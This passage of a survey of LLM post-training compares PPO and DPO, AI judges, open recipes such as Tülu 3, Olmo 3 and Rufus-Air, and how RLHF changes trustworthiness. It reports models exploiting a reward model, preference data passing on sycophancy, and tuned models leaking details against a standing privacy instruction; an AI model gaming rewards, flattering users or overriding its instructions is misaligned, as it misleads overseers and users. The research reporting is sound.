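Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on every dataset where they compared the two, by 0.7 points on average, but the choice of data mattered far more. Across the 14 datasets they tried with DPO, the model's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Two sets of Chatbot Arena votes left it worse than SFT alone, mainly because its safety score collapsed. With UltraFeedback, DPO scored 4.2 points above SFT, and PPO scored 1.2 points above DPO. Training took nine hours with DPO and three days with PPO.

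The difference was larger than the average in some categories. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger gaps and a theoretical reason for them. The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. In their example, the SFT model gives answers A and B 50% of the time each and never gives answer C. The data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. An assistant that gives A 10% of the time, B never and C 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, even though no judge has seen C. PPO's KL penalty rules this out because it applies to any answer the assistant writes.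 Real language models give almost no answer a probability of exactly zero, but DPO can still shift probability to answers outside the data. In a small simulation, it raised the probability of one such answer from 11% to 23%.

The danger is greatest when the preference pairs differ from the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues tested this on safety data with a Llama 2 7B model trained on Alpaca's examples. After DPO, only 55% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 72%. The researchers then had the model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model and repeated DPO on these on-policy pairs. After four rounds, 99.9% of answers were safe, though they were much less helpful than PPO's. This iterative version needs the reward model and generation step that DPO had removed.

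On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the DPO model solved nothing and often wrote meaningless code. The SFT model solved 15% and the PPO model 22%. DPO's zero looks more like a failed run than the limit of the method, and PPO had the advantage of a reward based on actual test cases. PPO also needed careful tuning. On another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO solved 18% of introductory problems, while the SFT model solved 39%. Larger batches and two other adjustments raised PPO's score to 44%. A developer without expertise in tuning PPO could easily have done worse with it than with DPO.

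Later results also favour on-policy pairs. In *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024), a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO scored 25% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval with ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, and 40% with pairs of answers written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. The second set also used a reward model instead of GPT-4 as the judge, and its rejected answer was always the worst one, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole gain. Olmo 3's success with off-policy pairs shows that on-policy data is not always necessary.

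By 2025, open developers had better data than UltraFeedback. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open datasets using the same DPO settings. A Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 50.1 after SFT, 51.4 after DPO on UltraFeedback, and 54.0 after DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data. They also combined the best pairs from all five datasets into a set that was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and gave better results on key benchmarks.

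### What is lost when a model judges

Zephyr uses GPT-4's judgements of what a person would want in place of human feedback. GPT-4 did well as a substitute for one annotator. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 60% of the time on average, while the students agreed with each other 56% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%.

However, different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, whereas a single model's bias affects every pair in the same direction and training reinforces it. GPT-4 also had to judge its own answers. Ivison and colleagues calculated that these received the highest average score in UltraFeedback, 4.50 out of 5, just ahead of ChatGPT's 4.48. They may well have been the best answers, but GPT-4's own scores cannot establish that.

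GPT-4 also evaluated the finished models, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favours verbose answers and models trained on its own outputs. Ivison and colleagues' experiment with PPO shows how such evaluations can mislead. When they weakened the KL penalty, so that the assistant followed the GPT-4-based reward model more closely, the assistant's AlpacaEval score kept rising while its mathematics score fell.

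Length is the best-measured bias. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that DPO on UltraFeedback made Tülu 2 13B's answers 40–45% longer, and that repeated rounds made them longer still. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval were about two and a half times as long as GPT-4's.

The DPO loss can also favour long answers, so the judge is only part of the cause. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If training makes every token of the chosen answer 1% more likely, this sum rises by about 1 for an answer of 100 tokens and by about 4 for an answer of 400. The same per-token change therefore lowers the loss more when the chosen answer is long.

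Researchers have responded by changing the loss. SimPO uses the average per token instead of the sum, and SamPO, proposed in the 2024 paper on length, counts an equal number of tokens from each answer. Both improved on DPO in that paper's accuracy tests, where the methods that helped gained 1.3% to 3% on average. The starting model also matters, as ordinary DPO did not lengthen the answers of a Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained with SFT, RLHF and DPO.

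Some evaluations, such as the length-adjusted AlpacaEval, correct for the bias towards longer answers, but this does not change the training data. Returning to human judges would not remove the bias either, because Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured longer answers.

A different machine judge would have produced different data. Djuhera and colleagues rescored the pairs in UltraFeedback and three other datasets with a separate reward model, which scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of cases. Some of the remaining pairs are probably near-ties and others reflect errors by the reward model. Preference data can also pass on habits that neither judge was set up to assess, such as sycophancy.

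## Tülu 3, Olmo 3, Rufus-Air and Marin: open recipes from 2024 to 2026

Zephyr and Tülu 2 made preference tuning cheap, but their models remained weak at mathematics and at following precise instructions. From late 2024, open developers therefore added reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, and preference tuning became one of several training stages. Four recipes show this development: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Rufus-Air from Amazon, and Snowball from Marin, an open project run by the non-profit Open Athena.

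| Recipe | Base model | Use of preferences | Other reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | Meta's Llama 3.1, up to 405B | DPO on answers that a model judged | Mathematics and precise instructions |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Ai2's own, 7B and 32B | DPO, mostly on a strong model's answers paired with a weak model's | Mathematics, code, instructions and chat |
| Rufus-Air (September 2026) | GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | Reinforcement learning against an open reward model, as the last stage | Six stages, from mathematics to web search |
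| Snowball (October 2026) | Marin's own, 67B | Preferences between single tokens | Tasks with checkable answers |

### Tülu 3: what each stage added

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data at the time. Ai2 released Tülu 3's data, code, evaluation tools and the checkpoint after each stage, so outsiders can see what each stage changed.

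Some preference pairs compared answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model with answers from other models. The next stage after DPO was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term the Tülu 3 paper introduced. The model earned a reward only if its final number was right or its answer met a stated constraint, such as a word limit. RLVR has no reward model for the trained model to exploit, but it works only for tasks that a program can check.

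The table shows the 405B model's scores. AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, and PopQA tests knowledge of little-known facts.

| Benchmark | SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
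| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| PopQA | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Safety (six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the average score by about two points, but nearly 90% of that gain came from AlpacaEval, where a model judges which answer is better. Scores on the other nine benchmarks rose by only about 0.3 points on average, and the MATH score fell. RLVR added another point to the overall average, 70% of which came from MATH. So each stage mostly improved the kind of task it trained on, and neither taught the model new facts.

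Tülu 3 also outscored Meta's assistants built on the same base models, although Lambert estimates that Meta spent far more on post-training. Its benchmark average was 65.1 against Meta's 62.9 at 8B, 76.2 against 74.1 at 70B, and 80.7 against 79.0 at 405B. The comparison somewhat favors Tülu 3, because Ai2 chose the benchmarks and used most of them to develop the recipe. Ai2 also trained Tülu 3 partly on answers from stronger models.

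### Olmo 3 and delta learning

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of assistant: Olmo 3 Think, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. For Think, Ai2 could not easily reuse its earlier method of having a model judge a varied pool of answers, because few open models produced reasoning traces that it could add to the pool.

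Delta learning relies on the difference in quality between two answers. For each of 200,000 prompts, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The method assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better, so no judge compared them. Human comparisons for these prompts, at $5 to $20 each, would have cost $1 million to $4 million.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this idea on a 7B model already trained on more than two million reasoning traces. They trained it further in two ways, once by imitating the chosen answers and once with DPO on the full pairs.

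| Training | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 72.9 |

Further supervised fine-tuning lowered every score, while DPO raised the average but made the model worse at following precise instructions. Zephyr's developers had seen the same pattern in a similarly controlled comparison with ordinary chat answers.

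The DPO loss helps to explain the difference. Each training step moves the weights in a direction proportional to

gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected)

Habits that the two answers share, such as restating the question, appear in both terms and largely cancel. That leaves the habits found only in the 32B model's answer, such as checking a result. SFT has only the first term, so the shared habits don't cancel.

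Suppose 5% of the steps in the model's own answers contain a mistake, compared with 8% in the chosen answers and 40% in the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers would raise the model's error rate towards 8%. DPO would make mistakes less likely, because they are five times as common in the rejected answers as in the chosen ones. Ettinger and colleagues similarly conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from.

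Later evidence suggests that answers from two models are often not enough. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained small assistants on answers from one pair of models at a time. Across five pairs, Qwen2 1.5B gained an average of 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 from a mixed preference dataset. The gain from the pair Ai2 had used, Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, was 0.17 points. The assistants were much smaller than Olmo 3, so the method may depend on what the model being trained can already do.

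For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 combined delta-learning pairs with pairs judged by a language model, and found that the two complemented each other. It also added multi-turn conversations and adjusted the pairs to favour concise answers, which should counter the usual drift towards longer ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that training on preference pairs with DPO can also pass on sycophancy, even when the data looks neutral.

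### Olmo 3 after DPO and reinforcement learning

The table shows the 32B versions of both assistants up to their final 3.1 releases. IFBench tests how well the model follows precise instructions of kinds it did not see in training.

| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | DPO | Final | Think: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
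| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

In Tülu 3, DPO mainly improved the chat score. In Olmo 3, it also clearly improved mathematics and programming scores, especially for Instruct, which started from much lower scores. But DPO lowered Instruct's safety score by three points, which may reflect weaker refusals of harmful requests.

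Reinforcement learning then greatly improved mathematics and instruction following but reduced the chat scores. Think lost all 9.5 points it had gained on AlpacaEval from DPO, and Instruct lost about a third of its gain. These losses are much larger than the benchmark's usual variation between runs of about 1.2 points. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a 7B model only on precise instructions. Adding chat prompts, with a model scoring the answers, prevented the loss in that experiment but not in the long 32B runs.

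Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B Think model with and without DPO and reinforcement learning to test whether DPO was still worthwhile when reinforcement learning followed. The model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO, 71.9 with reinforcement learning and 74.1 with both. The combined gain was nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that DPO taught the model something that reinforcement learning did not. However, each result comes from a single run, and differences of about a point may be noise.

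For the 32B Think model, reinforcement learning cost far more than DPO. Trying several learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement says the team later resumed the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of computing power, while the scores were still rising.

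Most of this computing power went into generating answers. Of the 28 eight-GPU machines in the 32B run, 20 generated reasoning traces, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and 8 updated the model. Even so, the 8 training machines spent three quarters of their time waiting for new answers. In Ai2's benchmark, generation became more than three times as fast when the software started new answers without waiting for the slowest one to finish and updated the model while it was still generating.

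### Rufus-Air: RLHF with borrowed judgements

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe for which Amazon commissioned no new human labels. The recipe starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 12 billion of 106 billion.

The SFT stage used 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Many of the examples were written by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting model beat the official GLM-4.5-Air assistant on four of five benchmarks. The official assistant has the same base model and had been through reinforcement learning. The SFT model scored 90.8 against 84.2 on AIME 2025 and 57.8 against 33.6 on IFBench, but it lost on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 68.2 to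 73.9.

This result is strong evidence that SFT can transfer ability, but it doesn't show that developers can do without reinforcement learning. Much of the data came from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so Amazon benefited from training that other developers had done.

Amazon then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning, starting with those whose rewards were hardest to exploit. It began with mathematics and code, where programs checked the answers. Later stages added instruction following, customer-service tasks, software repair and web search. RLHF came last, so that the model had less time to learn to exploit an imperfect reward model.

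Amazon used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly downloadable reward model, and took its prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The team removed faulty examples and used only the remaining 75,815 prompts, not the human judgements that came with them. The assistant generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and a penalty discouraged excessive length. The human feedback in this recipe therefore consists of whatever human preferences the reward model learned in its own training.

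The stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard questions and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. On creative writing, Rufus-Air still trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air assistant, which scored 60.3.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged these comparisons, so it is unknown whether people would see the same improvement. The stage was also meant to make answers less harmful, but the paper includes no safety benchmark, so its results are evidence only about helpfulness.

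Chang and colleagues also report three failures:

- Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts, including the faulty examples, noticeably harmed coding and instruction following.
- The more varied prompts of HelpSteer3 were too difficult for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met all the requirements.

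The failure with HelpSteer3 is surprising, because the reward model separated that dataset's chosen and rejected answers more widely than those of the other two candidate datasets. The average gap was 6.7 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.2 on HH-RLHF. Evidently, a reward model can do well on existing pairs and still be of little use in training a new assistant, whose answers differ from those in the pairs. Amazon had no fresh comparisons like Meta's, so it had to choose prompts on which its reward model worked.

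Instruction following improved through checklists that a larger model wrote for each prompt. Programs or a model judge checked each item. This raised the score on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8. It is probably easier to judge consistently whether an answer avoids shellfish for a user with an allergy than which of two answers is better overall.

### Whether 512 GPUs counts as accessible

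Chang and colleagues consider their computing needs small enough for teams outside the leading labs. SFT ran for about 13 days on 64 machines with eight H200 GPUs each, or about 832 machine-days, the most of any stage for which they give a figure. The reinforcement learning stages used 8 to 32 machines, with RLHF using only nine, including one for the reward model. In InstructGPT, by contrast, RLHF took 12 times as much computing power as SFT.

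The SFT run for Rufus-Air comes to about 160,000 GPU-hours, or $320,000 at $2 per hour, although H200s usually cost more than that. This is about 2,500 times as many GPU-hours as all of Zephyr's training, which took at most 64.

A team repeating the work could probably spend much less. Scores on held-out benchmarks stopped improving during the first of three passes through the data, and Amazon continued from a checkpoint just over halfway through the run. One pass takes 280 node-days, or about $108,000 at the same price.

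A team with fewer GPUs could also train for longer. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 106B model needs about 1,700 GB of memory, which fits on two of Amazon's machines before counting activations. With eight machines, one pass would take about five weeks if training slowed in proportion.

The later stages add expenses that GPU prices don't include. To train the model on software repair, Amazon ran each attempt in its own virtual machine, using a service that costs about $10,000 per month. Running BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark with 1,266 questions, once costs a few hundred dollars in search fees. The paper lists 22 authors and doesn't count the computing power used for failed experiments.

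A company, a national computing centre or a well-funded non-profit could therefore follow the full recipe. Most university groups could not, but they could still use its public data and reward model with a smaller base model.

### Marin Snowball and the missing data commons

Marin develops its models in public, including the failed experiments. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, the first Marin model to receive serious post-training. Snowball is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters for each token.

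The released version descends from 14 post-trained models, made with four techniques. SFT and RLVR work much as in the other recipes. Final-token preference optimisation compares possible next tokens after the same text, rather than whole answers, so developers can discourage a particular habit without changing much else. Model merging combines the weights of several checkpoints, so a team can join models with different strengths without more training. Most of the intermediate models got worse on at least some benchmarks, and the project tracked more than 100 versions. Feuer doesn't report a separate gain for each technique, so Snowball provides little evidence of how much the preference step contributed.

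Marin estimates that Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. In Marin's own evaluation, Snowball had an average rank of 8.1 and GPT-OSS had 8.9 (lower is better). This difference is not statistically significant, because it would have to exceed 4.1.

Feuer blames, in particular, the shortage of good public data for reinforcement learning and the open software for it, which is less mature than what the leading labs use. Some new labs buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams, which Marin chose not to do.

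Hall (2026) explains in *There is no posttraining data commons* why this data is so scarce. Developers can pretrain on documents that people wrote for other reasons, such as Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, each with a starting situation that the model can return to, a goal, tools and a way to grade the result. People rarely record all four while they work.

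Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions of their code, bug reports and automated tests. Even there, most of the raw material is unusable. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, began with about 90,000 proposed code changes. Only 11,407 had both a clear goal and a test, and 2,294 of those became working tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds as flawed. The final selection had 500 tasks, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken.

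Amazon had similar losses when it prepared tasks for web search. It started with 36,614 questions and removed any that the model could answer from memory or that were too easy or impossible, which left about 2,200. Developers also have to repeat part of this filtering for each new model, because a question that is difficult for one may be trivial for the next. The data therefore becomes outdated, much as human comparisons do.

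Hall's argument applies less to SFT and DPO. Amazon got nine million SFT examples from public datasets, and two open-weight models were enough to generate the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think. For these methods, strong open models have largely replaced the missing commons.

### Specialist teachers and on-policy distillation

Large developers of open-weight models have meanwhile moved to more elaborate recipes. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says he thinks recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three. The main new method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it.

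The developer first trains a general SFT model, then turns copies of it into specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. Each specialist goes through its own SFT and reinforcement learning. Finally, a single student learns from all of them. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist in that field assigns a probability to every token the student wrote. Training reduces

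loss = average over the student's answers of [log p(y₁)/q(y₁) + log p(y₂)/q(y₂) + …]

where p is the student's probability for a token, given the text before it, and q is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher only 10%, that token adds 1.8 to the loss, and training makes it less likely. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher 90%, the token subtracts 1.1, and training makes it more likely. The sum is the KL divergence from RLHF, with the specialist in place of the SFT model.

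Unlike ordinary distillation, this method trains the student on its own text, so the student can learn to recover from its own mistakes. It also gives far more information than reinforcement learning with a single reward per answer, since a 1,000-token answer yields 1,000 comparisons.

Separate specialists also reduce the interference between stages. Olmo 3 lost chat quality during reinforcement learning, and the developers of Rufus-Air could not tell which later stage had lowered its software repair score by two points. With separate specialists, training in one field cannot damage performance in another until the final stage, where every teacher contributes. Chang and colleagues mention this approach as an alternative to their sequence of stages but did not try it.

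The method is expensive because the developer must train every specialist with reinforcement learning before training the student. The teachers must also assign probabilities to text they did not write, and developers generally cannot get these probabilities from a commercial API. Open developers therefore need to train their own teachers or find suitable open-weight ones.

Not every large developer uses it. According to Interconnects, the report on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 describes SFT followed by joint reinforcement learning on text and images, and doesn't mention multiple teachers. GLM-5 goes through reasoning, agentic and general reinforcement learning stages, with distillation between them. All of these recipes depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, whether or not they use specialists.

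### Access to post-training in 2026

The obstacles that kept most open developers from preference tuning in 2023 are largely gone. Developers can now use DPO or GRPO instead of PPO, and download a reward model instead of building one. They can have a language model supply the comparisons, or use delta learning, which doesn't require a judge.

Fresh human data is still expensive, and open developers have mostly given up on it rather than finding a cheaper source. Their assistants therefore learn from other companies' models what counts as a good answer, and the developers have no independent human judgements to correct any bias those models share.

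Reinforcement learning has become a larger barrier as the tasks have grown longer. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power used for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. These are outside estimates, but the length of the tasks makes a large increase plausible. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt lasted 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model typically took 249 turns.

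Staffing is another constraint. Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), and those ten also handle pretraining, whereas an estimated 200 people worked on post-training alone for Llama 3.1.

In November 2026, Lambert concluded that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible", much as pretraining was at the beginning of 2023. Rufus-Air's success is consistent with this, since Amazon's recipe is competitive with open models of about the same size, which are well below the frontier, and its team stopped training on software repair when the computing budget ran out. Lambert believes enough funding and commitment can solve the problem. A developer without such funding can now afford SFT and DPO, and the difficult decision is how much reinforcement learning to attempt after them.

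## Pythia and Llama models on five tests of trustworthiness

The developers of Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air mainly measured their models' abilities and how much judges liked the answers. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured five properties that such tests mostly miss: toxicity, agreement with stereotypes, recognition of moral wrongs, truthfulness and protection of private information. They tested each Pythia and Llama model before tuning, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO. Only the recognition of moral wrongs improved. Stereotyping and truthfulness got worse mainly during SFT, and privacy got worse mainly during PPO or DPO.

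### Design

Li and colleagues started from four base models: Llama 7B and three sizes (1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B) of Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They used about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They trained each model by SFT on the chosen answers, then ran PPO and DPO separately from that checkpoint. PPO used a public 6B reward model that matched the human judgement on 69% of held-out pairs.

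SFT and preference training therefore used the same prompts and the same chosen answers, unlike in InstructGPT. For the two largest models, the learning rate was also the same at every stage. But SFT always came first, so the large change from base model to assistant happened during SFT. The study can show at which stage a property changed, but not whether DPO would have changed it as much if it had come first.

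### Results by stage

| Test | What counts as a failure | Overall change | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic continuations of a text | No clear change | Slight rise at SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with a stereotype | From under 40% to over 80% | Mostly SFT |
| Moral wrongs | Failing to call a wrong action wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |
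| TruthfulQA | Picking a wrong answer | Accuracy down 25% on average | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing private details | Leaks up 12% on average | Mostly PPO or DPO |

The 25% and 12% figures appear to be relative changes, not percentage points. Li and colleagues also report a 31% improvement on moral wrongs, which matches a relative fall from 56.8% to about 39%. They report a 150% rise in stereotyping, which is only possible as a relative change.

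In the toxicity test, the models continued about 1,200 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Each model wrote five continuations per opening, and only the most toxic one counted, so the test measured the worst case, whereas OpenAI had reported averages for InstructGPT. The changes in toxicity were small and varied between models. They were just as small with harmless openings and with instructions to be offensive.

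### Two tests in which one answer is always right

The stereotype test asks the model whether it agrees with each of 1,152 statements about 24 demographic groups, and the right answer is always "no". The moral test asks whether each of 983 actions, such as looking at another student's exam, is morally wrong, and the right answer is always "yes". A model that simply said "yes" more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical.

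Before tuning, the models recognised 43% of the wrong actions and agreed with fewer than 40% of the stereotypes. After PPO, they recognised 62% and agreed with over 80%. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users, a form of sycophancy. This might also explain some of the improvement in recognising wrong actions. Adding harmless actions to the test, for which "yes" would be wrong, could rule this out.

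### TruthfulQA scores close to chance

The TruthfulQA questions had four or five options, so guessing would give 20–25%. In an earlier version of the study (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), which used slightly different settings, Pythia 6.9B's accuracy was 37.9% before tuning, 25.6% after SFT, 24.2% after PPO and 30.5% after DPO. Accuracy was therefore already low before tuning, and it fell to near chance after SFT and PPO.

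Pythia 2.8B's score fell from 36.8% to 13.8% after SFT, which is worse than guessing. The model may have become more likely to choose the misconceptions, or it may have stopped answering in the required form. It has to repeat one of the options, and any other reply counts as wrong. The base models repeated an option 92–100% of the time, but Li and colleagues give no such figures for the tuned models. Training on conversations could easily have made the model do so less often, much as broad imitation of ChatGPT lowered LLaMA's score on a test that required short, exact answers.

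Tuning can also raise truthfulness. Meta's tuning raised Llama 2 70B's score on TruthfulQA, and Anthropic's own models did better on honesty tests after RLHF on the same kind of data as HH-RLHF.

### What the privacy test measures

In the privacy test, an instruction tells the model that, for example, phone numbers are private. The user then lists several people's numbers and asks for one of them. The test covers 18 kinds of information in 1,800 prompts.

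A leak in this test would harm nobody, because the user already has the number, but the test shows whether a model puts a standing instruction ahead of the user's latest request, which matters in practice. The result also depends on the model's ability. In the 2024 version, Pythia 70M leaked only 17% of the details before tuning, while Pythia 6.9B leaked 92%, probably because the smaller model could not find the right number. A higher leak rate after preference training may therefore partly reflect better compliance with requests, which judges of helpfulness reward.

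### Copying answers and comparing them

Li and colleagues attribute the toxicity results to SFT copying the flaws of the chosen answers and preference training discouraging flaws that are more common in the rejected ones. An automatic classifier rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Preference training probably also discouraged flaws that were more common in the rejected answers for Zephyr and Olmo 3.

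The explanation fits the fall in toxicity at the second stage better than the rise at the first. SFT makes a model more toxic only if the chosen answers are more toxic than what the model would have written itself, and the classifier's figures do not include that comparison.

The same mechanism can also do harm, because preference training amplifies any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, whether or not anyone wanted it. If judges usually preferred the answer that gave users what they asked for, training will strengthen compliance, even where an instruction forbids it.

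Some pairs in HH-RLHF also have bad chosen answers. When a user asks whether blonde people are dumb, the chosen answer says that some stereotypes are well-founded. When another asks how to steal an identity, the chosen answer recommends malware, while the rejected one only asks how the user plans to do it. SFT and preference training both push the model toward these chosen answers.

### Tracing changes to the training data

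To check that the data caused the changes, Li and colleagues estimated how much each training example contributed. They used influence functions, which approximate what would happen to the loss on a test example z′ if a training example z had slightly more weight:

influence of z on z′ = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. If the parameter changes that help the model learn z also help it produce z′, the influence is negative, so giving z more weight in training would lower the loss on z′. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 7 billion rows and columns, so the researchers used an approximation. Their test examples were pairs of the model's own answers from before and after a training stage.

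They then reversed the sign, scaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1, and averaged them. A positive average means the training data pushed the model towards the observed change.

| Model and property | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, stereotypes | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Llama 7B, stereotypes | 0.115 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Pythia 6.9B, privacy | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| Llama 7B, privacy | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

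The pattern matches the test results, with SFT contributing most to stereotyping and preference training most to privacy leaks, but this is only modest support. The researchers scaled each stage's scores by that stage's largest value, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The PPO scores also describe the reward model rather than the assistant. Li and colleagues suggest removing the most harmful examples, but they did not test this directly by retraining a model without them.

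### Limits of the comparison

The SFT data in this study were not good demonstrations, because each chosen answer came from a language model and was only the better of two. Training Zephyr to imitate similar answers made it worse. A model trained on carefully written examples, like LIMA's, might not have lost truthfulness or picked up stereotypes, so the study tests SFT under unfavourable conditions.

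The preference data did not target most of the five properties either. HH-RLHF's judges compared answers for general helpfulness and harmlessness, not for accuracy or privacy. Llama 2's data did include separate safety comparisons, and tuning almost eliminated the model's toxic answers.

The models are also small and old. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger ones because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But that research measured models' trustworthiness without examining how training changes it.

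### DPO with and without SFT

DPO's effects differ between the two versions of the study. In the 2024 version, DPO cut Pythia 2.8B's privacy leaks from 82% to 17% and raised Pythia 6.9B's missed moral wrongs from 38% to 54%. In the published version, DPO increased privacy leaks and reduced missed moral wrongs. One possible reason is that the published DPO models started from SFT models, while the earlier ones may have started from the base models, since their scores were often closer to the base models' scores than the SFT models' scores were.

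The earlier results are also evidence against the explanation that the model simply tends to say "yes". After DPO, Pythia 6.9B agreed with 80% of the stereotypes, up from 38%, but it said "yes" less often on the moral test.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether the starting point matters by comparing Pythia and Llama models after SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. The preference data included HH-RLHF. The models continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier marked continuations that portrayed the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often it marked continuations about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than those about men and women.

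| Model | Base | SFT | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
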